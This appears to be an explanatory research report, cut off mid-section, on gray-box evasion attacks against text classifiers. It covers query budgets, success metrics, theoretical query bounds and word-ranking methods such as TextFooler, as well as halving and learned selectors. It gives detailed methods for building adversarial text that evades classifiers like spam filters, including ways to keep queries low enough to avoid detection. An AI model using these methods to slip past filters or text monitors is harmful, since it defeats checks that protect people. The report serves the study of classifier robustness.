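# Gray-box evasion attacks on text classifiers: generating adversarial text with few queries

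## What is a gray-box evasion attack?

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam. An evasion attack alters an input to a trained model so that the model mislabels it. (Tampering with the training data is a different attack, called poisoning.) In a gray-box evasion attack, the attacker cannot see the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but has partial knowledge, some of which may come from submitting a few texts and noting the answers. Evasion attacks are older than modern language models. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), mentions two groups who demonstrated evasion of the linear classifiers in spam filters in 2004.

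Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) give an example in *LBA*. A film review praises a spy film that somehow escapes its own clichés "to be the best espionage picture to come out in weeks". The classifier is a version of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. It labels this review positive, but replacing "best" with "preferable" and leaving the other 20 words unchanged flips the label to negative. A reader would find the new sentence a little odd but would hardly take it for a bad review.

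BERT is the victim model here. The altered review is an adversarial text because BERT mislabels it, although a reader would still give it the original label. A query is one text submitted to the victim model, together with the model's output. The attack that found this swap received only the predicted class after each query, and its query budget, the maximum number of queries allowed, was 100 for the review.

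Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, the paper behind an attack called TextFooler that later work still uses as a baseline, put the attacker's task as two conditions. Write F for the classifier, x for the original text and x′ for the altered one. Then x′ must satisfy

F(x′) ≠ F(x) and Sim(x′, x) ≥ ε

where Sim is an automatic similarity score and ε is the lowest score the attacker will accept. Guo and colleagues add a third condition, that the number of queries spent on x′ is at most η, the query budget.

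These conditions don't ensure that the correct label stays the same. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* that changing "the movie is great" to "the movie is awful" will flip a sentiment classifier's answer, but is useless as an attack because the new answer is correct. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, whereas faint noise on an image rarely changes what a person sees in it. Jin and colleagues therefore also require that human readers give the changed text its original label and that it read naturally. A similarity threshold only approximates these requirements.

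### What the attacker knows, sees and may ask

Three things separate one attacker from another: what they know beforehand, what each answer contains, and how many queries they may make.

An attacker who has the model's weights can compute gradients. For each part of the input, a gradient gives the direction in which a small change would raise the model's error and how fast the error would rise, so the attacker can immediately see which words matter. But the model represents words as points in a numerical space, and following the gradient may lead to a point that matches no actual word. The attacker still has to search for a real word nearby.

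An attacker who cannot see the model's weights has to work from its outputs. A soft label gives a confidence score for each class, say 0.93 positive and 0.07 negative. If deleting one word from a review lowers the positive score to 0.71, the attacker learns that the word supported the positive prediction, even though the predicted class is still positive. A hard label gives only the predicted class, so the same deletion would return "positive" again. The attacker would see no difference until a change moved the text across the decision boundary, the border in the space of inputs where the predicted class changes. Vassilev and colleagues call attacks that rely on soft labels "score-based" and those that rely on hard labels "decision-based".

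| Setting | Known beforehand | What each answer contains | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Architecture and weights, often the training data too | Everything, gradients included | No practical limit, since the attacker can run the model |
| Black-box | Little or nothing about the model | Soft label or hard label | Anywhere from a handful to many thousands |
| Gray-box | No weights, but perhaps the architecture, similar training data or a similar public model | Soft label or hard label | Few, sometimes none |

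The black-box and gray-box rows overlap, and researchers have never agreed on where to divide the two categories. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) sorts text attacks into white-box, soft-label black-box and hard-label black-box, with no gray-box category.

### Competing meanings of "gray-box"

Papers that do use the term describe attackers with very different powers. For Xu and colleagues, a gray-box attacker has full access to the victim model while training a generator, a second model that rewrites reviews, and then loses that access. They train the generator by connecting it to a frozen copy of the victim. Gradients cannot pass through the discrete choice of a word, so during training they replace each choice with a Gumbel-softmax sample, a mixture over the whole vocabulary that puts nearly all its weight on one word. The victim's gradients can then push the generator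 toward reviews that the victim mislabels, while other terms in the training objective keep the reviews close to the original wording and meaning. After training, the generator writes adversarial reviews without querying the victim.

Chiramal and Soh (2025), in *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI*, object that this requires the architecture and weights in advance, which an attacker on a real system would struggle to get. Their own gray-box attacker never has the victim's weights. It writes text to fool surrogate models, which are publicly available stand-ins that it can run and inspect, and hopes that the text transfers, meaning that it also fools the victim. The attacker still has to know the type of classification and the names of the classes. Chiramal and Soh demonstrate the attack on only a few sentences. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*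 (2023), a survey of attacks on camera systems, treats "grey-box" as another name for transfer attacks.

In a third usage, a gray-box attacker knows some facts about the victim model. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of computer vision, gives the attacker the architecture without the parameters, or training data similar to the victim's. Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*, study classifiers that detect hateful memes. Their attackers have either the training dataset or a public object detector that the victim uses as a component. The second case is plausible because developers often build on free components. In *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), the attacker similarly knows which pretrained model the victim started from and some details of how its developers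 tuned it.

Papers sometimes give the same attacker different names. *Wild Patterns* (2017) and *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) both describe an attacker's knowledge as a list of four items: the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the learned parameters. Both consider an attacker who knows only the features and must find substitutes for the other three. *Wild Patterns* calls this attacker gray-box, while *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* calls it black-box. In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) class their work as black-box but add in brackets "sometimes noted as greybox". Their attacker knows neither the weights nor the architecture but receives a probability with each prediction.

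The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which aims at common terminology, uses "gray-box" for a range of cases between full knowledge and almost none. The attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, or the model and its parameters but not the training data. Other common assumptions are that the attacker has data from the same distribution as the training data and knows how the system turns raw inputs into features. In each case, the attacker has this knowledge before the attack begins. Someone who starts with no knowledge and sends queries is a black-box attacker in NIST's scheme, however much the queries reveal.

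In this report, an attack is gray-box if the attacker lacks the victim model's weights but has partial knowledge of the model, or gains it through a few queries. Unlike NIST's definition, this one excludes attackers who have the model's parameters. It also excludes the attack by Xu and colleagues, which needs the victim's gradients during training. It is broader than NIST's definition in that it includes query-limited attacks, which their inventors mostly call black-box.

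The argument for including them is that their queries give the attacker partial knowledge of the victim model. TextFooler starts by deleting the words of a text one at a time and recording how the confidence scores change, which lets the attacker rank the words by their influence on the victim's answer. If such a ranking would count as partial knowledge when leaked by the developer, it should probably also count when the attacker measures it. The attack by Guo and colleagues gets only hard labels, so it counts how often a change at each position has flipped the label and uses the counts to decide which candidates to query. Those counts also give the attacker rough, local information about the victim model.

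This definition doesn't clearly separate gray-box from black-box attacks, because nobody has fixed how many queries count as "a few". *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* puts the budgets of earlier black-box attacks between 1,000 and 100,000 queries. Vassilev and colleagues regard fewer than 1,000 as typical of recent techniques, and Guo and colleagues allow between 50 and 1,000 depending on the length of the text. A ceiling of about 1,000 queries per text fits most of the relevant work, but it is a convention. For any given study, the label "gray-box" or "black-box" matters much less than what the attacker knew, what the classifier returned and how many queries the attacker could make.

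### Four dimensions of access

*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) is a "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security. It offers a more detailed way to record those facts, classifying attacks along four dimensions.

The first dimension is whether the attacker can query the victim model before sending the final input. A malware author, for example, may have no way to test against the detector on the target's machine. If queries are possible, the second dimension is the information returned, which may be a hard label, the scores of the k most likely classes ("top-k"), or the scores of all classes. The other two dimensions are the quality and quantity of the attacker's own data. Quality is how much the data overlaps with the distribution behind the victim's training data, in the inputs or in the labels. This overlap can be absent, partial or complete. Quantity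 is either enough to train a useful model or not. An attacker with no data can still download a public pretrained model that someone else trained on very good data. Suya and colleagues treat this as a sub-dimension and rate the quality of such an attacker's data by the data used to train the downloaded model.

TextFooler queries the classifier interactively, receives complete scores and has no data of its own. The attack behind the spy-film example is the same except that it receives hard labels. The attack by Chiramal and Soh relies mainly on pretrained models.

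Suya and colleagues built the scheme from 164 attacks, all on image classifiers, published from 2014 to 2023. Their grid has 24 combinations of data and access, and they found no attacks for 12 of them. Those 12 include every case in which the attacker has plenty of data that overlaps only partly with the victim's, which they consider perhaps the most realistic situation. Only one attack in the survey was designed for top-k scores.

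Those counts don't directly cover text, and some of the distinctions change for text classifiers. The top-k category nearly disappears in a two-class problem such as spam or sentiment, because the two scores add up to one and an attacker who sees the top score can work out the other. Pretrained models matter at least as much for text as for images. Suya and colleagues warn that attackers outside the image domain may not find suitable ones, but Chiramal and Soh counted more than 474 public models trained on a single dataset, the IMDB film reviews. Suitable models would be harder to find for a security-critical classifier with private training data.

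Researchers also disagree about what deployed services return. Guo and colleagues focus on hard labels because, they say, most real-world interfaces provide no confidence scores. Suya and colleagues say most return scores for a few likely classes, citing Google's image-labeling service as an example. Neither paper gives a count of services. The answer probably varies by product, and it matters because scores give the attacker far more information per query than a hard label does.

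### How to measure an attack

Attack success rate is the share of originally correctly labeled texts for which the attack produces a mislabeled version. Evtimov and colleagues write it as a count, with y for the true label:

attack success rate = (number of texts with F(x) = y and F(x′) ≠ y) / (number of texts with F(x) = y)

Belde and colleagues compute it from the classifier's accuracy before the attack, A₀, and after it, A₁:

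attack success rate = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀

If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly before an attack and only 90 after it, both formulas give 810/900, or 90%. They agree as long as the attack doesn't change the 100 reviews that were already misclassified. Counting only texts that were originally classified correctly is important when the classifier is weak. The meme classifiers that Evtimov and colleagues tested were right only 60 to 70% of the time, so counting every error as a success would have given a success rate of 30 to 40% without any attack.

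A success rate should also be reported with a query count, but papers count queries differently. Belde and colleagues average the queries over successful attacks only. This makes an attack that often fails look more efficient than it is, because a failed attempt can try every candidate word before stopping, and the average leaves those queries out. Guo and colleagues count every query toward the budget, including those used to find a first, crude adversarial text to improve on.

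Perturbation rate is the share of words that the attack changes:

perturbation rate = (number of changed words) / (number of words in x)

In the spy-film review, the rate is 1/21, or 4.8%. An older attack, TextHoaxer, changed seven of the 21 words in the same review, a rate of 33%, and its version begins "sorta manages to eloped the cuffed of its singly". A low rate is better, but it guarantees little by itself, since replacing "great" with "awful" also changes only one word.

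Semantic similarity is meant to catch such cases. A sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a long list of numbers, produces a vector u for the original and v for the altered text, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

semantic similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The score depends on the encoder, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. Jin and colleagues and Guo and colleagues use Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, while Belde and colleagues use a newer model, all-mpnet-base-v2. The score also depends on text length. Jin and colleagues found it more stable for texts longer than about ten words, which is a problem because researchers often test on single sentences.

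### Why queries are scarce

Suya and colleagues note that commercial services may charge for each call and cap the number of calls, and that attackers want to avoid suspicion. Guo and colleagues explain that an attack can look suspicious because it sends a great many similar inputs. The most common way to find the important words, as Belde and colleagues describe it, uses one query per word before replacing any. For a review of 215 words, the average in the IMDB dataset, that means sending 215 copies of the text, each missing a different word, which ordinary customers do not do.

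Attackers do not always have a limited number of queries. Suya and colleagues describe an attacker who runs the victim model on their own hardware, inside an encrypted enclave that hides the weights but allows any number of queries. Nobody monitors these queries, and additional ones cost nothing.

Researchers have their own reason to limit queries, since each one requires a full run of the victim model. Belde and colleagues want fewer queries mainly so that people without expensive graphics processors can test large classifiers. That aim is sensible, but an attack that needs little computation in a laboratory may still be easy to detect in a service's logs.

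The query budgets in published experiments are also only loosely connected to real limits. Guo and colleagues set theirs from the average number of queries TextFooler needs, allowing 50, 100 or 150 for film reviews of about 20 words and 400, 700 or 1,000 for the long IMDB reviews. These budgets make the comparison between attacks fair, but they are not based on any provider's prices, rate limits or alarm thresholds.

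## How much can a few queries reveal?

A hard label from a classifier with C classes gives an attacker at most log₂(C) bits of information. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Each hard label therefore gives at most one bit for a spam filter and at most two bits for a news classifier with four topics.

Most answers carry less, because the attacker could have guessed them. Suppose an attacker deletes one word from a positive review and is 95% sure that the label will stay positive. The average information in the answer is then

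−0.95 × log₂(0.95) − 0.05 × log₂(0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits

A hard label gives the attacker a full bit of information only when they cannot predict it at all, which usually means that the text is close to the decision boundary.

A soft label can carry far more information than a hard label. A two-class model's confidence score, rounded to two decimals, has 101 possible values, so it can carry up to 6.7 bits. With four decimals, the maximum is 13.3 bits.

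Linear classifiers show what an attacker can do with the extra bits. A linear classifier gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features present, and turns the total into a score s between 0 and 1. In the common version called logistic regression, anyone who sees the score can recover the total:

w · x + β = ln(s / (1 − s))

Here x lists the features of the text, w their weights, and β is a constant. When deleting a word lowers the positive score from 0.93 to 0.71, as in the earlier example, the total falls from 2.59 to 0.90, so the word's weight is 1.69. Two queries have measured it, and the attacker also knows that removing words worth another 0.90 will flip the label. (In a model like BERT the effect of a word depends on the words around it, so a measurement of this kind is only a local approximation.)

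Each score gives one equation, so d + 1 well-chosen queries recover all d weights and the constant. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) reports that copying logistic regression models trained on several small datasets took 41 queries on average with scores and about 2,050 with hard labels, 50 times as many. On models with more than two classes, rounding the scores to four or five decimals made no difference, and even with two or three decimals the copies were much more accurate than those made from labels alone. An attacker who only wants to evade a classifier doesn't need a full copy, so these figures indicate how useful scores are relative to labels, not how many queries an evasion attack needs. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, found a similar gap for attacks on large language models, which took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw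 only the answer text and about a hundred when it also saw the model's scores for each piece of text.

### A lower bound from counting

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, ask how many queries an attacker needs to do at least half as well as one with full access. A learning algorithm turns a random training sample into a classifier, and the attacker may move any input by at most a distance ε. For a given classifier, let η be the share of inputs that a fully informed attacker could get mislabeled. The query-limited attacker makes q queries and must then commit to a single rule for changing every possible input. The query complexity is the smallest q for which some attacker's rule achieves an error of at least η/2, and does so for at least 99% of training samples.

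This attacker knows the task (including the correct label of every input), the data distribution and the learning algorithm, and it has unlimited computing power. It doesn't know the training sample or any random choices made during training. If it knew both, the definition would be pointless, because the attacker could rerun the training and obtain the same classifier without any queries.

Half of η is a convention, and other definitions are possible. In *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) require a perfect attacker, one that finds an adversarial input whenever one exists, and count its queries relative to the number of inputs it attacks.

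The lower bound follows from counting the attacker's possible outcomes. Each query can depend only on the answers so far, so the attacker's whole plan is a tree that forks at every yes-or-no answer. After q answers there are at most 2^q endings, each with one rule for changing inputs. Let p be the largest share of possible classifiers that any single rule can defeat, with each classifier weighted by how likely training is to produce it. Together, 2^q rules defeat at most a share 2^q × p. An attacker who wants to succeed with probability 1 − κ therefore needs

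2^q × p ≥ 1 − κ, which means q ≥ log₂((1 − κ) / p)

Głuch and Urbanke reach the same inequality through entropy, a measure of average information.

Suppose no rule works against more than one in a million of the possible classifiers, and the attacker accepts a 1% risk of failure. Then (1 − κ)/p is 990,000. The attacker needs at least 20 queries, because 19 answers allow only 524,288 endings and 20 allow 1,048,576. The theorem covers two-class classifiers that return hard labels, but the same counting works for other outputs. With four classes, the tree forks four ways at each query and the minimum drops to ten queries. With a score rounded to two decimals, it forks 101 ways and the minimum is three.

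The bound grows slowly, since p has to halve for each additional query. To guarantee that an attacker needs 1,000 queries, p would have to be about 10⁻³⁰¹, which would require the classifier's errors to vary enormously from one training sample to the next. If the possible classifiers share so many mistakes that one rule defeats half of them, the bound is a single query.

### Which classifiers need many queries?

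Głuch and Urbanke analyze two examples on artificial data. The first is a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. The inputs lie on two parallel line segments, one for each class. Where the training sample leaves a long gap on one segment, the decision boundary bulges toward that segment, and a small step can cross it. The attacker has to find these bulges, and finding one gives almost no information about where the others are. The number of queries must therefore grow at least in proportion to m, the number of training samples. The proof applies to an attacker who has to come close to the full white-box error, but not to one who needs only half of it.

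The second example is a quadratic network, a neural network with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. It has to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in d dimensions, and its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. Because the spheres are symmetric, the ellipsoid's weak spots are equally likely to point in any direction, and the attacker has to find that direction. This gives a lower bound of order d on the number of queries, again for an attacker who has to come close to the white-box error. The proof replaces the network's real errors with a simpler set, a single spherical cap in a random position, and Głuch and Urbanke conjecture that the real errors are at least as hard to find. They also expect about d² queries to be enough, because an ellipsoid has on the order of d² parameters.

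Linear classifiers look much less secure. On the two segments, a linear classifier would learn a straight line, which an attacker can locate by finding two points on it. This takes two binary searches, and the number of queries doesn't depend on m. More generally, an attacker has little to learn about a boundary with few parameters. This argument is informal, but it is consistent with how easily attackers can copy linear models.

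Another theorem relates the number of queries to accuracy. Suppose that a classifier mislabels a share δ of inputs without an attack and a share η under the best attack, and that no input within the attacker's reach is mislabeled by more than a share C × δ of the possible classifiers. The attacker then needs at least log₂(η / (3Cδ)) queries. This guarantee is strong when errors are extremely rare, as with the quadratic network, whose estimated error rate can be 10⁻²⁰. It is very weak for ordinary text classifiers. If a sentiment classifier is wrong on 10% of reviews before an attack and 91% after it, then η/(3δ) ≈ 3, so even with C = 1 the theorem guarantees only that the attacker needs at least two queries.

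None of these bounds provides a method for a successful attack. The 20 queries in the example above are a minimum for an attacker who can choose ideal questions, but there may be no text whose label answers such a question.

### Algorithms for the attacker

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, had earlier approached the problem from the other side, with algorithms that are guaranteed to work. Their attacker is a spammer with an ideal message t, which the filter blocks, and one harmless message, which it lets through. The spammer can submit any message and gets back a hard label. Changing the message has a cost:

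cost(x) = a₁|x₁ − t₁| + … + aₙ|xₙ − tₙ|

where xᵢ and tᵢ are the values of feature i in the new message and the ideal one, and aᵢ is the price of changing that feature. Removing the product's name, for instance, would cost more than removing most other words. The goal is the cheapest message that gets through. A family of classifiers counts as learnable if some algorithm always finds that message with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the descriptions of the classifier and the starting messages. If the algorithm always gets within a factor k of the lowest cost, the family is k-learnable.

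For linear classifiers with continuous features, Lowd and Meek prove that the attacker can get within a factor 1 + ε of the lowest cost, for any small ε. The algorithm starts from a blocked message and changes its features one by one to match the harmless message, until the label flips. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. A binary search on that feature finds a point very close to the boundary. From there, the algorithm measures how far each of the other features has to move to flip the label, which gives that feature's relative weight. The attacker then returns to the ideal message and changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, because spreading the change over several features would never lower the cost. This method took about 2,050 queries in the model-copying experiments.

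Word features usually record only whether a word is in the message, so binary search is impossible because there are no values in between. Even finding out whether a given word can ever affect the label is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. A word with a small weight matters only if some combination of other words brings the total to just short of the threshold. Looking for such a combination amounts to the subset-sum problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target.

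The spammer can do well without solving that problem. Lowd and Meek show that if every added or removed word counts equally, an attacker can always evade the filter with at most twice the smallest possible number of changes. The algorithm starts from the harmless message, which it treats as the ideal message plus a long list of changes. It undoes any change it can without the filter blocking the result, replaces pairs of changes with a single new one where possible, and stops when neither step works. It can't stop with more than twice the minimum number of changes. If it did, another solution would have fewer than half as many, and the most useful change in that solution would do more to evade the filter than the two least useful changes in the current one combined, so the algorithm would have found that swap and continued.

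A polynomial number of queries can still be large. With 20 changes in place and 980 other words to consider, one pass through the possible swaps could take 186,200 queries. Even with a version of the algorithm that uses fewer queries, the median attack in Lowd and Meek's spam-filter tests took between 9,000 and 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list.

For some classifiers, no algorithm can do well. Lowd and Meek describe one that lets through exactly two messages, one of which the attacker already has. If the attacker would prefer the other, they can find it only by a lucky guess or by trying an exponential number of messages, because almost every query returns the expected answer, "blocked", which gives them almost no information.

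In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) extend the guarantees to classifiers where one of the two classes forms a convex set, a region that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Linear classifiers are a special case. The attacker doesn't need to learn the full boundary, which can take exponentially many queries for a general convex set.

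Suppose the blocked messages form the convex set and cost is the weighted sum of changes, as above. The messages with cost at most c then form a diamond-shaped region around the ideal message. With D features the diamond has 2D corners, and at each corner only one feature differs from the ideal message. If the filter blocks every corner, it blocks the whole diamond, by convexity, so evasion must cost more than c. If any corner gets through, the attacker can evade the filter at cost c. A binary search over c then approximates the lowest cost. With 1,000 features and ten search steps, this takes at most 20,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues give a faster variant and prove that no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal result with fewer than D queries.

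The result depends heavily on how the attacker measures distance from the ideal message. With straight-line distance, the region around the ideal message is a ball, which has no corners to check. Any algorithm that guarantees a result within a factor of two of the smallest distance needed to evade the classifier then needs at least (4/3)^((D−2)/2) queries in the worst case, or more than a million for D = 100.

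### From feature vectors to words

The counting argument carries over easily to text. It doesn't use distances, so the attacker's rule can be a list that gives each text one permitted rewrite. The results for particular classifiers don't carry over, because they rely on the geometry of segments and spheres. They also assume that a step shorter than ε never changes the correct label, and no such distance exists for words.

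The algorithms have a similar problem. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker has to submit actual emails, and that turning a point in feature space back into an email is generally hard. The algorithm for yes-or-no features comes closest to handling text, but it measures a change only by counting the words added or removed. A spammer can append unrelated words to a sales pitch and still sell the product. Someone altering a film review has far fewer options, because the result must still read as the same review. And if the model takes word order into account, a list of the words present isn't enough to describe the input.

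Practical attacks don't use a single rule for all inputs, which is a bigger mismatch. TextFooler and the attack by Guo and colleagues make new queries for each text. An attacker who makes 100 queries for each of 1,000 reviews makes 100,000 in total, but never has to understand the classifier as a whole. Głuch and Urbanke mention that it is equally valid to ask how many queries it takes to attack one given input, and the answer can be very different. In their nearest-neighbor example, the boundary around any one input depends on only a few training points. The number of queries needed to attack that input should therefore stay about the same as the training set grows, even though the number needed to find a rule for all inputs grows with m. A high query complexity in their sense doesn't protect an individual text.

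Attacks that use soft labels can need very few queries per input. In *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers*, Suya, Tian and colleagues (2017) attacked spam classifiers that returned a confidence score. After each answer, their method updates a statistical estimate of how the score varies with the features, then queries a point where the estimate is either promising or very uncertain. Against a neural network, with a fairly tight limit on the size of the changes, it needed 16 queries on average to find the first success, compared with over 400 for random search. The attack changed 55 continuous features of an email and didn't produce any actual emails.

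A hard-label attack can yield far less than one bit per query. Suppose an attacker can replace any one of 20 words with any of 50 alternatives, and exactly one of the 1,000 possible rewrites flips the label. The classifier labels one text at a time, so the attacker has to try the rewrites individually. This takes about 500 queries on average, and the first answer carries only about 0.01 bits. Picking one rewrite out of 1,000 takes about ten bits, so ten yes-or-no questions would be enough if the attacker could ask each time whether the right one is in a given half of the remaining rewrites.

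An attack that stops at its first success gets the same label on every query before that, so its tree has only q + 1 endings instead of 2^q. The requirement becomes (q + 1) × p ≥ 1 − κ. With p at one in a million, the minimum number of queries rises from 20 to 989,999.

Attackers have two ways around this. With soft labels, even a failed attempt shows whether the change helped, so the attacker can keep telling good candidates from bad ones. With hard labels, the attacker can start with a heavily altered text that the classifier already mislabels, as Guo and colleagues do, and then try to undo the changes. Such a crude rewrite is much easier to find because it would fool a large share of the possible classifiers. From there, the next query could plausibly return either label.

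## How does an attacker find the words that matter?

With soft labels, the usual method is deletion scoring, the word-by-word deletion that TextFooler starts with. For a text x that the victim model assigns to class Y, Jin and colleagues define the importance of a word w as

I(w) = F_Y(x) − F_Y(x without w)

where F_Y is the model's score for class Y. A drop in the positive score from 0.93 to 0.71, as in the earlier example, gives the word a score of 0.22. When a deletion flips the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new class's score. With two classes this exactly doubles the result, which moves such words up the ranking. After scoring every word, TextFooler discards function words such as "the" and "when" and tries to replace the others in order of importance.

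*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) had already split the task into ranking the words and altering the top ones. Its attack, DeepWordBug, replaces each word in turn with "unknown", the entry a model uses for anything outside its vocabulary, and records the drop in the score. This replacement simulates the attack's next step, which misspells the top-ranked words ("Artist" becomes "Artsit") so that a model with a fixed vocabulary treats them as unknown. TextFooler ranks words by deleting them but then replaces them with synonyms, so it measures the effect of removing "best" from a review, for example, when the attack would change it to "preferable".

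DeepWordBug also has two scores for models that process text from left to right. For "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", the head score compares the text up to "favorite" with the text up to "my", and the tail score compares "favorite restaurant" with "restaurant". Someone who runs the model can get all the head scores in a single pass, but an attacker who gets one answer per text would have to query every beginning and every ending, which takes about twice as many queries as deletion scoring.

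### What scoring leaves of the budget

An attacker with a budget of 100 queries who scores a 20-word review at one query per word has 80 left (ignoring one more query for the unaltered text). TextFooler considers up to 50 synonyms per word, so the attacker can test all 50 for the highest-scoring word and 30 for the second. Filters for part of speech and sentence similarity remove some synonyms before any query, so the real attack gets a little further. With a 215-word review, the budget runs out during scoring, with 115 words still unscored and no replacements tried.

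TextFooler succeeds far less often on a tight budget. In one set of tests by Guo and colleagues, it succeeded on 26% of texts with the smallest of three budgets, 75% with the middle one and 96% with the largest.

Ranking words with fewer queries reduces only part of an attack's query count. When Jin and colleagues attacked BERT without a query limit, TextFooler needed 166 queries on average for film reviews of about 20 words and 1,134 for reviews of about 215 words. Ranking accounts for roughly 12% of the queries for the shorter reviews and 19% for the longer ones. Nearly all the other queries test synonyms, so a ranking can also save queries by reducing the number of words the attacker has to try.

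### Cheaper rankings with soft labels

An attacker can use fewer queries by deleting many words at once. *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (Ghosh and Rusert, 2024) describes an attack that removes each half of the text in turn, then keeps searching in whichever half caused the larger drop in score. Finding one word takes about 2 × log₂(n) queries for a text of n words. The attack stores earlier scores, so later words take fewer queries. On IMDB reviews, the first word took 17 queries on average, the first two took 25 and the first ten took 57, while deletion scoring took 231. A 100-query budget would then leave 75 queries after the second word, almost the same as for the 20-word review.

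However, halving often finds the wrong words. In 583 of 1,000 IMDB reviews, the top word by deletion scoring was not among the first ten that halving found. (It was not among ten words picked at random in 921.) This is probably because a strongly positive and a strongly negative word in the same half can cancel out. Halving also takes more queries if the attack has to change many words, up to nearly 2n to search the whole text.

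Belde and colleagues combine the two methods. Their best variant deletes one sentence at a time, picks the sentence with the largest effect, and then deletes its words one by one. If a 215-word review has 12 sentences of about 18 words, finding the first word takes about 30 queries.

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, object to ranking words by deleting them. Removing a word damages the sentence, so the attacker can't tell whether the score fell because the word mattered or because the sentence no longer made sense. They instead rank each word by multiplying its attention score by the largest drop in the victim's score when a synonym replaces the word. The attention score is the weight a neural network gives the word when it classifies the text. The attacker gets it from their own network, without querying the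 victim. That network is trained on Yelp restaurant reviews to attack an IMDB classifier, and on IMDB reviews to attack a Yelp classifier.

Testing every synonym of every word would take far too many queries, so the attacker groups similar candidates by locality-sensitive hashing. A sentence encoder turns each altered text into a vector. The attacker draws five random directions and records whether the vector points toward or away from each one. This gives each text a five-bit code, and texts with similar vectors usually get the same one. The attacker then queries one randomly chosen text per code. To avoid splitting similar texts by bad luck, the attacker draws 15 sets of directions and keeps the set that produces the fewest groups.

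This still takes at least one query for each word that the attack might replace. *Explain2Attack* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2020) removes the ranking queries. The attacker trains two networks on data that resembles the victim's. One, the selector, picks a fixed number of words from each text, and the other predicts the label from those words alone. The selector is trained to make those predictions accurate, so it learns which words carry the most information about the label. The attacker then discards the second network and uses the selector's internal scores to rank the words of any new text.

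The table compares each method with deletion scoring. Only figures within a row are comparable, because the studies used different synonym lists and constraints.

| Ranking method | Victim and texts | Average queries: deletion scoring → new method | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, as tested by Belde and colleagues | DistilBERT, IMDB | 425 → 484 | 99% → 98% |
| Sentence first, then words (Belde and colleagues) | DistilBERT, IMDB | 425 → 362 | 99% → 98% |
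| Sentence first, then words (Belde and colleagues) | Llama 3, IMDB | 430 → 454 | 98% → 97% |
| Attention and hashing (Maheshwary and colleagues) | BERT, IMDB | 1,130 → 750 | 98.8% → 98.4% |
| Learned selector (Hossam and colleagues) | BERT, IMDB | 981 → 874 | 87.1% → 87.7% |
| Learned selector (Hossam and colleagues) | BERT, 20-word reviews | 182 → 184 | 84.9% → 85.2% |

Halving finds the first word with few queries, but it increased the total for the complete attack in the tests by Belde and colleagues. They let the attack change every word if necessary, the condition that suits halving least. In Ghosh and Rusert's own tests on Yelp reviews, halving saved 72 queries, or 32%, and reduced effectiveness by five points. The headline saving of about 25% that Belde and colleagues report is relative to halving. Compared with deletion scoring, the same variant saves 15% of queries on DistilBERT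 but needs slightly more on Llama 3.

Attention and hashing saved 380 queries per review. Deletion scoring uses only about 215, so at least 165 of the saved queries must come from the replacement stage. The ranking may be better, since the attack changed 6.9% of the words instead of 9.0%. The attack also stops at the first synonym that flips the label, whereas TextFooler tests all the candidates for a word and keeps the successful one closest in meaning.

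The learned selector should save about 215 queries per IMDB review, but it saves only 107 because it ranks words less well, so the attack has to change 22 words on average instead of 18.7. On 20-word reviews, the queries needed for the extra replacements cancel out the whole saving. Hossam and colleagues also report results from whichever training dataset worked best for each victim model, and a real attacker could identify that dataset only by trying several.

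Ranking doesn't always save queries at all. When Maheshwary and colleagues replaced words in random order, using the synonym list of an older attack called PWWS, they needed 508 queries per IMDB review, compared with 563 for their full method. But random order changed 13.3% of the words instead of 7.5%, and success fell from 96.4% to 90.5%. In this test, the main benefit of ranking was a less heavily altered text. (One result is puzzling. Attention scores alone needed 851 queries, although they cost nothing to compute and produced a better ranking than chance.)

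### Ranking words from labels alone

With hard labels, deletion scoring would give nearly every word a score of zero. *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) masks several words at once, which brings the text closer to the decision boundary, where the label changes. It then uses LIME, a standard tool for explaining individual predictions, to work out which masked words were responsible for the change.

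For a text of n words, the attack makes n copies with random words masked and queries each copy once. It then fits a linear model to the labels:

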